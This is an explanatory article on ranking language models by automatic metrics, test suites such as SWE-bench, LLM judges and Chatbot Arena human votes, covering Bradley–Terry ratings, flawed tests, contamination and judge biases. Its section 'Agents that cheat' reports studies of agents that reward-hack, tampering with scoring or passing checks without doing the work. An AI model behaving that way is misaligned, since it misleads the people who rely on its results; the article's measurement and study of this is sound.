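# Combining automatic metrics, language-model judges and pairwise human votes to rank language models

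## The three ways of scoring a language model, and how they came to be combined

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request. Many language models now do the same jobs, and people who build, buy or study them want to know which are better. Published rankings use three scoring methods. Metric-based evaluation runs a fixed procedure over the output, such as matching an answer against a reference answer, counting the words the two share, or running a program the model wrote through a suite of tests. An LLM (large language model) judge is a second language model that grades an output or chooses between two. A pairwise human vote is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same request, usually made without knowing which models wrote them. In an overview from late 2025, Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, counts four methods because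 he treats multiple-choice tests and answer-checking programs separately. He notes that papers and technical reports often give results from two or more methods.

### One sum, three scores

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes two models' replies to a question about the total price of five novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct answer is $280, but one model answered $115 and the other $295.

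In metric-based evaluation, a short program extracts the number from each reply, compares it with 280 and gives both replies a score of 0. It gives the same scores every time it runs, with no credit for a close answer.

The LLM judge here was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The researchers gave it the question and both replies, and asked it to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, explain its reasoning briefly, and then pick the better reply or declare a tie. A judge can also grade one reply at a time, on a scale of 1 to 10. When comparing two replies to a math problem, GPT-4 listed the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295 and declared the second reply correct. When the researchers gave it the same problem without the replies, it correctly got $280.

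Chatbot Arena, a free website that the university research group LMSYS opened in 2023, collects human votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor picks one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Given the same two replies, a visitor who does the sum would presumably choose "both are bad", while one who skips it might choose $295 because it looks more plausible. The site asks visitors to compare replies rather than score them because thousands of strangers don't share a scoring scale.

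Results from automatic metrics and language-model judges are easy to turn into a ranking. A model that answers 14,000 of 16,000 test questions correctly scores 87.5%, and a judge's grades can be averaged in the same way. Human votes are harder to turn into a ranking because each vote compares only two models, and no two models are compared against exactly the same set of others.

### Turning votes into ratings

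The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each model a single number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Fitting the model means searching for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable, taking all the votes together. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to every strength changes nothing. Leaderboards usually stretch the numbers onto the Elo scale, familiar from chess, where the formula becomes

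P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400)).

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. The best-fitting gap between their ratings is 400 × log10(64/36), or 100 points. A gap of 200 points corresponds to winning 76% of votes, and a gap of 400 to about 91%. If B is rated 100 points above C, A's predicted win rate against C is 76%, even if no voter has compared them. This is convenient, but it depends on the method's main assumption, that one number per model can account for every pairing.

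Chess federations use Elo's running update instead of refitting every rating after each game. A player's new rating is the old one plus K × (result − expected result), where K sets how far one game can move a rating. If K is 32, a player who beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points, and one who beats an opponent rated 400 points higher gains 29. Each update depends on the ratings left by earlier games, so the same results in a different order can produce different final ratings.

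Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, then switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post announcing the switch, gives two reasons. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they improve or decline, but most language models stay the same from day to day. LMSYS also had the complete record of votes, so it did not need a method that players around the world can apply one game at a time. It counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Because the new method assumes that a model does not change, LMSYS also began rating versions of commercial models separately instead of grouping them. Two versions of GPT-4 were then rated 1201 and 1152. The newer version had the lower rating, though LMSYS thought a change in who was voting might explain part of the difference.

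LMArena, the company that now runs the site, still fits its rankings with Bradley–Terry. In the worked example that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, the code behind the leaderboard, the top model has a rating of 1124, with a 95% confidence interval from 1118 to 1131, and the runner-up has 1098. With a 26-point lead, the top model would win only about 54% of votes against the runner-up.

### Checking word overlap against people

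Researchers were comparing scoring methods long before chatbots. Around 2000, people scored machine translations, which could take weeks or months, but developers wanted to know every day whether their last change had helped. *BLEU*, by Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, offered a substitute in 2002, a metric that counts the words and short phrases a machine translation shares with one or more professional translations and penalises output that is too short.

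Scoring a text by the share of its words that appear in a reference can reward nonsense. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", a candidate consisting of the word "the" seven times gets a perfect 7 out of 7, because every word in it appears in the reference. This is a failure of *validity*, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to. Papineni and colleagues fixed this by counting each word at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. "The" occurs twice, so the score falls to 2 out of 7.

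*Reliability* is a separate property, the extent to which a measurement repeats when the items, raters or runs change. The naive count is reliable in this sense because it gives seven out of seven every time. To test the reliability of the finished metric, Papineni and colleagues divided 500 test sentences into 20 blocks and scored each block separately. Two commercial systems averaged 0.081 and 0.090. The gap was small but consistent enough across blocks to give a t-statistic of 3.4, above the 1.7 needed for significance at the 95% level.

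They then compared the scores with the ratings of ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese. The metric ranked three machine systems and two human translators in the same order as the English speakers did. Yet the paper warns that scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgement. For example, a fluent "East Asian economy" loses marks if every reference translation has "economy of East Asia", and such accidents cancel out only over a whole test set. Researchers therefore distinguish *item-level* agreement, on single answers or comparisons, from *system-level* agreement, on the order of whole models. The metric's match with the English speakers was at the system level.

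Other researchers also checked overlap metrics against human ratings. Coughlin (2003), in *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality*, compared two such metrics with 124 human evaluations and found that they correlated closely with human judgments, provided that the systems translated the same texts or the test set was large enough. A year later, Lin applied the idea to summaries in *ROUGE*, where even a simple large-scale human evaluation would have taken more than 3,000 hours. Lin measured how well systems' average overlap scores correlated with their average human scores, again at the system level. All three studies used human ratings to check the metrics, but those ratings were not part of the score that a new system would later receive.

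### Joining human ratings and model probabilities

In *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) combined human and statistical evaluation into one score. They argued that because human raters look at one sentence at a time, they will favor a model that copies good sentences from its training data or repeats the same safe sentence. Statistical measures, by contrast, reward a model for giving some probability to everything people write, but barely penalize it for occasional nonsense.

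The proposed measure, HUSE, is based on how well the best possible classifier can tell human sentences from model sentences in an equal mix of the two. The score is twice the classifier's error rate, so 0 means that it can always tell them apart and 1 means that it can do no better than chance. No one can build this classifier directly, but Hashimoto and colleagues proved that it needs only a sentence's probability under the model and its probability in human writing. The classifier labels the sentence as human if the second probability is larger.

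The model supplies the first number. For the second, the researchers asked 20 online workers to rate how typical each sentence was and averaged their ratings. On a sample of Reddit comments, this average had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence occurred. The two numbers place each sentence as a point on a plane, and a simple program labels it by looking at its 16 nearest neighbours. The score is twice the share of wrong labels.

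Developers often lower a model's "temperature" so that it picks its more probable words more often. The results showed that this can improve human ratings but worsen the joint score. For a system that writes headlines, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the score based on human ratings alone from 0.58 to 0.92. The joint score fell from 0.53 to 0.26, because the system no longer produced many of the headlines that people write.

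HUSE requires the model's probabilities, which evaluators can't obtain for many commercial systems, and about 20 ratings per sentence. It also addresses a common fault in how papers evaluate models. Hashimoto and colleagues looked at the 26 papers on text generation at a leading 2018 conference. Fourteen reported human ratings and some measure of diversity, six reported only human ratings, and six reported no human ratings. Papers that used both human ratings and a probability-based measure nearly always took them from different settings of the model, a careful one for the ratings and a freer one for the probability-based measure. This gave readers the false impression that the system could be both good and varied at the same time.

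### Three columns on one leaderboard

All three methods met on a single public table in June 2023. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed Arena ratings from 42,000 votes, scores on MT-Bench and accuracy on MMLU. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. MMLU is a multiple-choice examination in 57 subjects, which a program marks. Some of the rows:

| Model | Arena rating (human votes) | MT-Bench (LLM judge, out of 10) | MMLU (% correct) |
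|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1227 | 8.99 | 86.4 |
| Claude-v1 | 1178 | 7.90 | 75.6 |
| Claude-instant-v1 | 1156 | 7.85 | 61.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1130 | 7.94 | 70.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 1061 | 6.39 | 52.1 |
| Alpaca-13B | 930 | 4.53 | 48.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 826 | 2.61 | 47.0 |

The bottom of the table shows why the group wanted more than one column. LLaMA-13B is a raw model, trained to continue text, and Vicuna-13B is the same model after further training on conversations. Their scores differ by five points on MMLU and by 235 points on the Arena, where a gap that size means people would prefer Vicuna in about 79% of votes.

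Zheng and colleagues, largely the same team, concluded that evaluators should use both kinds of benchmark because one measures core capability and the other measures what people like. Their best evidence shows the opposite pattern from the LLaMA example. They trained a small LLaMA on only about 3,000 selected conversations, and its MT-Bench score more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. With a much larger set of conversations, MMLU rose to 47.1 but MT-Bench only to 6.00. The model had learned little from the small set beyond a style that GPT-4 rated highly. Judged by MT-Bench alone, the two versions would have seemed equal.

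LMSYS also had a practical motive, because votes come in slowly. In July it was using MT-Bench to score new models such as Llama 2 while it waited for enough votes (LMSYS, 2023). Eleven models on the June list had no Arena rating.

*Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. The top four models make six pairs. MT-Bench and the Arena agree on four and disagree on two, both involving GPT-3.5, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Over the 19 models with a figure in every column, tau is 0.87 between MT-Bench and the Arena and 0.67 between MMLU and the Arena. So the judge followed the voters better than the examination did across all 19 models, which differed enormously.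 It followed them rather poorly among the top four, where a buyer would most want to know the order, though four models are too few to prove much.

The standard measure of agreement on single verdicts is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two raters agree in a share p of cases and would agree in a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while two humans agreed on 81%. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement, so 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70. With ties included, GPT-4 and the experts agreed on 66% of comparisons against a chance rate of 33%, a kappa of about 0.49. Strictly, c depends on how often each rater gives each verdict, which can change kappa a great deal. If both raters chose the first answer nine times out of ten, they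 would agree 82% of the time by chance, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17.

MT-Bench and Arena scores agree closely, but they are not independent. LMSYS based the MT-Bench questions on the kinds of request it saw on the Arena, and chose GPT-4 as judge after checking it against human votes. Chiang and colleagues sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or keep arriving fresh, and by whether the standard is a correct answer or a preference. MMLU and the Arena differ on both, so when they disagree about a model, the cause may be the questions rather than the scoring method.

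### What people do with several sets of scores

The June 2023 table lists the scores in separate columns. This loses no information, but a reader who finds GPT-3.5 second in one column and fourth in another has to decide which ranking to trust.

Other benchmarks, such as SuperCLUE for Chinese-language models, merge the results of several methods into a composite score, which is a single number or ranking. Someone then has to choose weights or a statistical model to combine the results. HUSE is unusual because the guessing game determines how its two components combine.

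One method can also correct another. Suppose an LLM judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. People then check a random sample of 200 and pass 63% of them, whereas the judge passed 71% of the same sample. The judge's pass rate is about eight points too high, so a better estimate for the full set is 62%. Human judgement is the only target here, and the judge's verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate it with a given precision.

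## Scoring with fixed answers and tests

Metric-based evaluation needs no judge once someone has written the answers or the tests. Its simplest form is exact match, under which both replies to the book-buying sum scored 0. To make answers easier to extract, the evaluator asks the model to end its reply in a set form, such as "Answer: 280". The scoring program then compares that answer with the written one, ignoring differences that shouldn't count, such as dollar signs, commas and capital letters. The model's accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match.

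If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 questions, that is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points either way. With 16,000 questions, the interval extends about 0.6 points either way.

### Word overlap and meaning

Exact match doesn't work for translations or summaries, which can be correct in thousands of different wordings. Overlap metrics instead give partial credit for wording shared with a reference. BLEU calculates the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, multiplied by a penalty for short output. ROUGE, in its most common form, calculates the share of the reference's words or phrases that occur in the output.

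Suppose the reference is "The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke", and two models produce these sentences:

| Output | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE (single words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did reduce the risk of stroke | No | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Strokes were just as common among patients taking the drug | Yes | 0 | 0.22 |

The wrong sentence omits one word of the reference. All 8 of its words match, as do 6 of its 7 two-word runs, 4 of its 6 three-word runs and 2 of its 5 four-word runs. The geometric mean of these four fractions is 0.69, and the penalty for being one word short lowers the BLEU score to 0.61. The correct sentence shares only "the drug" with the reference, so it has no matching three-word run and its BLEU score is zero.

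Accidents like this cancel out over a whole test set only if they affect every system about equally. Papineni and colleagues expected them to cancel out, but a model that habitually rephrases will score lower on every item than one that sticks to the reference's vocabulary.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced BERTScore in 2019 to fix the problem with paraphrases. A language model called BERT turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word's meaning and the words around it. A program pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the output and averages the similarities, which gives a recall score R. Pairing each word in the output with the most similar word in the reference gives a precision score P, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). "Strokes" now gets nearly full credit for matching "stroke", so the correct sentence scores much higher.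 The wrong sentence still scores very high, because eight of the nine reference words have an identical partner and the missing "not" accounts for only one term in the average.

### Running the output

For computer code, evaluators can run the program instead of comparing its wording with a fixed answer. The best-known example is SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the bug. The second set passes on the old code and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model doesn't see the tests and gets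 credit only if all of them pass.

Evaluators can check other tasks by their final state. If an agent (a model that takes actions through software) has to change a customer's booking, a program can then compare the database with its expected contents. In many security exercises the agent has to find a hidden string of characters, and a program checks the string.

Tests are quick and reusable and need no manual review, as METR's *Research Update* (2025) notes (METR is a research group that measures what AI models can do). If the software environment is stable, the same patch gets the same result every time. Anyone with access to the tests can also read the rule and find out why an answer failed, which is why so much is known about what goes wrong.

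### Errors in the answer key

Some reference answers are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on the 2023 leaderboard, contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

Test suites can also be wrong, though their errors are less visible. OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in 2024. It later rechecked 138 of the 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description does not mention, so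 a patch that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that were not in the description.

The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is less certain. Epoch AI, another research group, put it at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's result implies about 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the 500, even if every task it did not audit is sound. I trust the higher figure more because it comes from task-by-task review, though engineers may disagree about how much a model should be able to guess.

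OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Investigator agents working with a researcher judged 200 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated the share at roughly 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The best pass rate by then was 80.3%. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80%. Flawed tests can raise scores as well as lower them, because some accept incomplete fixes, and this may explain some of those passes.

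### Misread answers

A correct answer can also fail because the program misreads it. In the book-buying sum, a model that replies "The total is $280, or $28 per book" is right, but a program that takes the last number in the reply will record 28 and mark it wrong. A model that stops at the total gets the mark. Such differences in format can easily affect scores more than differences in arithmetic do.

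Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran into a related problem in 2023 and described it in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The same model, LLaMA-65B, scored about 64% on MMLU with one evaluation program and 49% with another. The programs used slightly different prompts. One chose an answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, while the other compared the probabilities of the full text of each option. Both methods are repeatable, but scores from one can't be ranked against scores from the other.

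### Leaked tasks and full marks

Language models are trained on large collections of public text that can include the test itself, a problem called contamination. OpenAI began to suspect it in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the model's reasoning included an option that the tests required but the description didn't, along with roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. To investigate, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each task and up to 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce them. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the description and the exact fix, including line numbers.

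These examples show that leakage happened at all three companies, but not how many points it added or whether one company's model gained more than another's, which is what a ranking depends on.

Agents with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination". It is easier to catch than training on the answer, because the record of the run includes the search.

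A test is saturated when the best models all score near the top. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If 16% of the tasks are flawed, a model without inside knowledge of them might struggle to get much past 84%, and differences of a point or two near that level could come from chance, leaked answers or lucky guesses about what the tests check. Harder replacements don't stay hard for long. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

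### Patches that pass the tests but not the reviewer

Even if the tests are sound and nothing has leaked, a patch can pass them all and still be unacceptable to any project. METR has measured this twice.

The METR study of August 2025 used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them, and 38% of its attempts (± 19 points) passed the tests written by the original developers. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None of the 15 could be merged into the project without more work. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. The staff guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing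 patch.

Four patches is a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't the people who run the projects. The second study, by METR (2026), addressed both problems. Four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The set also included 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so human review is also far from perfectly repeatable.

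| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 18, from two projects | 95, from three projects |
| Models | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewers | METR staff | 4 maintainers |
| AI patches reviewed | 15 | 296 |
| Pass rate by tests | 38% | about 56% |
| Pass rate by review | 0% | about 21%, or 31% after adjustment |

The adjustment divides the maintainers' acceptance rate for the agents' patches by 68%, their acceptance rate for human patches. This cuts the gap between tests and review from 35 points to 24, but maintainers would still not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR cautions that the agents had one try and no feedback, whereas a human developer would revise after the first review, so better instructions might close much of the gap.

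The gap doesn't seem to be the same for every model, which matters for ranking. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 did almost equally well on the tests, with 61 and 60 passing patches. But judging by the maintainers' comments, GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models on code quality, which the tests do not measure.

All five models are now more than a year old. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't repeat the experiment. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades models against criteria for mergeable code, building on a method in which open-source maintainers wrote the criteria. Its best score in October was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, published no test-only score for the same tasks, so the size of the gap today is unknown. A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect measure of quality. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed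 6,774 AI-written changes that projects had merged and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects.

### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company opened in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's broad definition of cheating includes both tampering with the scoring and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, so these rates can't simply be subtracted from a model's score on another benchmark.

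A study from another security company comes closer to doing that. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 security tasks and had every run audited. Removing the passes obtained by cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold and one model's not at all, so it could change the models' ranking as well as their scores. Strictly warning the models not to cheat lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

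The wording of instructions can also affect whether agents cheat. When Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Hiding the tests makes it much harder to write code that merely satisfies them, but correct code can then fail because the tests call a function by a name the agent couldn't have guessed. Benchmark designers have not found a way to hide tests without risking this problem.

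Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail that includes what reviewers found, which hidden requirements the tests assume, how the organisers checked for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. None of this requires a new scoring method, and readers could use the second score to see whether flawed tasks affect the ranking.

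### Where tests are still the firmest ground

Defenders of fixed tests can fairly say that people found most of these faults because they could inspect the scoring rule. An engineer can find the line in a test that rejects a good patch, but it is much harder to find out why a thousand voters preferred one answer. METR warns against reading a 60% score as 60% of real problems solved, but does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

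The case for fixed answers and tests is strongest where passing the check is nearly the same as doing the job. Examples include whether a sum is right, whether a program returns the correct output for a given input, and whether a new version of a model can no longer do something the old one could. For these questions, a vote or a judge's opinion is at best a substitute for the check, and researchers can test a pairwise ranking by seeing whether it matches the ranking by accuracy.

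Scoring with fixed answers and tests is weak for work that depends on judgement, and the choice of tasks adds a further bias. Developers train models heavily on problems that a program can mark, so a benchmark made of such problems tests what models have been trained on most. A model's accuracy in mathematics would have been a poor guide to how it did when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in November 2026. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

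A failed test may also be better evidence than a passed one. In the 2026 study, maintainers reviewed failed patches from 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI found many more such errors in its audit, but it audited tasks that a strong model kept failing. Where the tests have been checked, it therefore makes sense to treat a failure as close to final and a pass as provisional. Some current indices do this by using tests as a gate, which sets the score to zero if the tests fail.

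## Scoring with a language model as judge

An LLM judge can score work that nobody can write a test for, such as a letter of complaint or an explanation of a tax rule. It is also cheap. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, paid about $157 for some 60,000 verdicts from five models. But users can infer a judge's standards only from its verdicts, which depend partly on how users prompt the judge.

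### Asking for a verdict

Han and Kim use a typical prompt. The judge receives a user's request and two answers, without the names of the models that wrote them, and the question "Which response better serves the user's request?" The judge justifies its choice in up to three sentences and ends with a line containing A, B or a tie, so that a program can read the verdict.

Grading answers separately takes fewer calls than comparing them in pairs, because 20 models need 20 grades per question but 190 comparisons to cover every pair. However, a grade depends on what the judge counts as a 7 or an 8. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro grade the same 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in quarter-point steps. The two judges gave the same grade to only 16.7% of the answers and differed by 0.54 points on average. Averaging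 over many answers removes random differences of that size, but not a judge's tendency to grade one model's style more generously.

Both judges in that experiment followed a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an output. The criteria were relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Even with a rubric, a judge that favours an answer's formatting may raise its marks on all five. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a stricter format, in which the judge picks the better of two answers on each criterion and the answer that wins on most criteria wins the comparison. Among models with a marked bias for or against their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

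Because the order of the answers can affect the verdict, careful evaluators ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. They then need a rule for verdicts that differ. Suppose the judge picks model X's answer when it comes first and declares a tie when it comes second. Han and Kim record a tie. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, record a win for X, and record a tie only when the judge picks opposite winners or ties both times. Both rules are reasonable, but they produce different numbers of ties, and ties pull every win rate towards 50%.

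Evaluators can also reduce the number of comparisons by giving every model the same opponent, often called an anchor. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a table of results from the benchmark of the same name, covers 72 models on 500 requests. GPT-4 compared each model's answers only with those of an early version of GPT-4. This required 72 pairings, whereas comparing every model with every other would require 2,556.

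The choice of anchor affects how well the scores separate models and which models they favor. Suppose two strong models beat a weak anchor on 95% and 97% of 500 requests. The difference is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. But under the Bradley–Terry model, those win rates imply a gap of 92 rating points, and the better model should win 63% of direct comparisons. Over the same 500 requests, a 63% win rate is about six standard errors from an even split. An anchor that is very weak, or one that no model can beat, therefore makes strong models much harder to tell apart than a direct comparison would. The anchor's style also affects every score. If its answers are terse and the judge favors detail, every wordy model gains.

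### Order and length

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it in 21 judges from nine providers by showing every pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was 19.2 points away, so one position won about 69% of the time. Low bias in one model doesn't guarantee low bias in others in the same family, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points.

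Swapping the order stops this bias from helping one model more than another, but if the order decides the verdict, the pair ends as a tie and adds almost nothing to the ranking. Norman and colleagues found that the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench comparisons when the answers changed places. On JudgeBench, a harder set whose labels depend on objective correctness, the median was 17%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench, so the strongest judges may avoid this problem.

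The evidence on length is harder to reconcile. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias has become a minor concern, at least with their prompt. However, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6% of the time, and that rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list did so 39.4% of the time.

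GPT-4o was also one of the 21 judges, with a correlation of 0.003. Both results can be right because they measure different things. In a collection of ordinary answers, some long ones are thorough and others ramble, so the effects of length can cancel out in a correlation. Rewriting an answer comes closer to isolating the effect of length, though it may also change the answer's quality. The rewriting result is more worrying for a ranking, because a developer can train a model to write in whatever form the judge scores highly.

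### Do judges favour their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. It is hard to measure mainly because a strong model that chooses its own answer 80% of the time may have written the better answer that often.

One way round this is to use people as the standard. *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, formerly LMArena, 2026) reports that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans prefer those answers. For example, if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of its battles, a rate 70% higher would be 68%. In the study, which Han and Kim summarise, twelve models judged 1,460 English-language battles from 2026, and most favoured answers from related models as well as their own.

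Yang and colleagues instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. They took answers from 20 models to 100 requests and kept pairs whose average grades from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within a quarter of a point of each other. Each model then judged its own answers against those paired with them from other models, in both orders. They counted how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

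LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose itself in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear bias.

The baseline doesn't separate a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for a style it also writes in. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer will pick the designated answer about half the time in pairs written by other models. If its own answers are always the longest, it will pick them every time and get a bias of +0.5, even though it doesn't favour them for being its own. Some of the reported bias may therefore come from style. Arena's comparison with voters has the same limitation.

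Chen and colleagues chose tasks with known answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming to check which preferences were deserved. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when the other model's answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time.

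Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that last figure besides self-preference in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A model that got a problem wrong is probably bad at judging answers to that problem, whoever wrote them. They therefore took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than its opponent's, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, its mistake has nothing to do with authorship.

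In their rerun of the same mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answer an average 54.1% probability of being better on the 20 problems it got wrong. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, which leaves an excess of 20 points. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's initial figure was 35.5%, but its excess was only 0.3 points. Across reruns of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons, only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline.

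The baseline matters for rankings because a judge that favors wrong answers from every model equally adds noise to the ranking but doesn't raise its own model's position. By this measure, earlier studies greatly exaggerated judges' bias toward their own models. But some judges were far above the average. On MMLU, the excess was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, and seven of the eleven judges showed a significant excess, compared with two on the mathematics test. Most of the models Roytburg and colleagues tested are also older than those in the two 2026 studies that found a bias, and nobody has rerun Arena's study with the Roytburg baseline.

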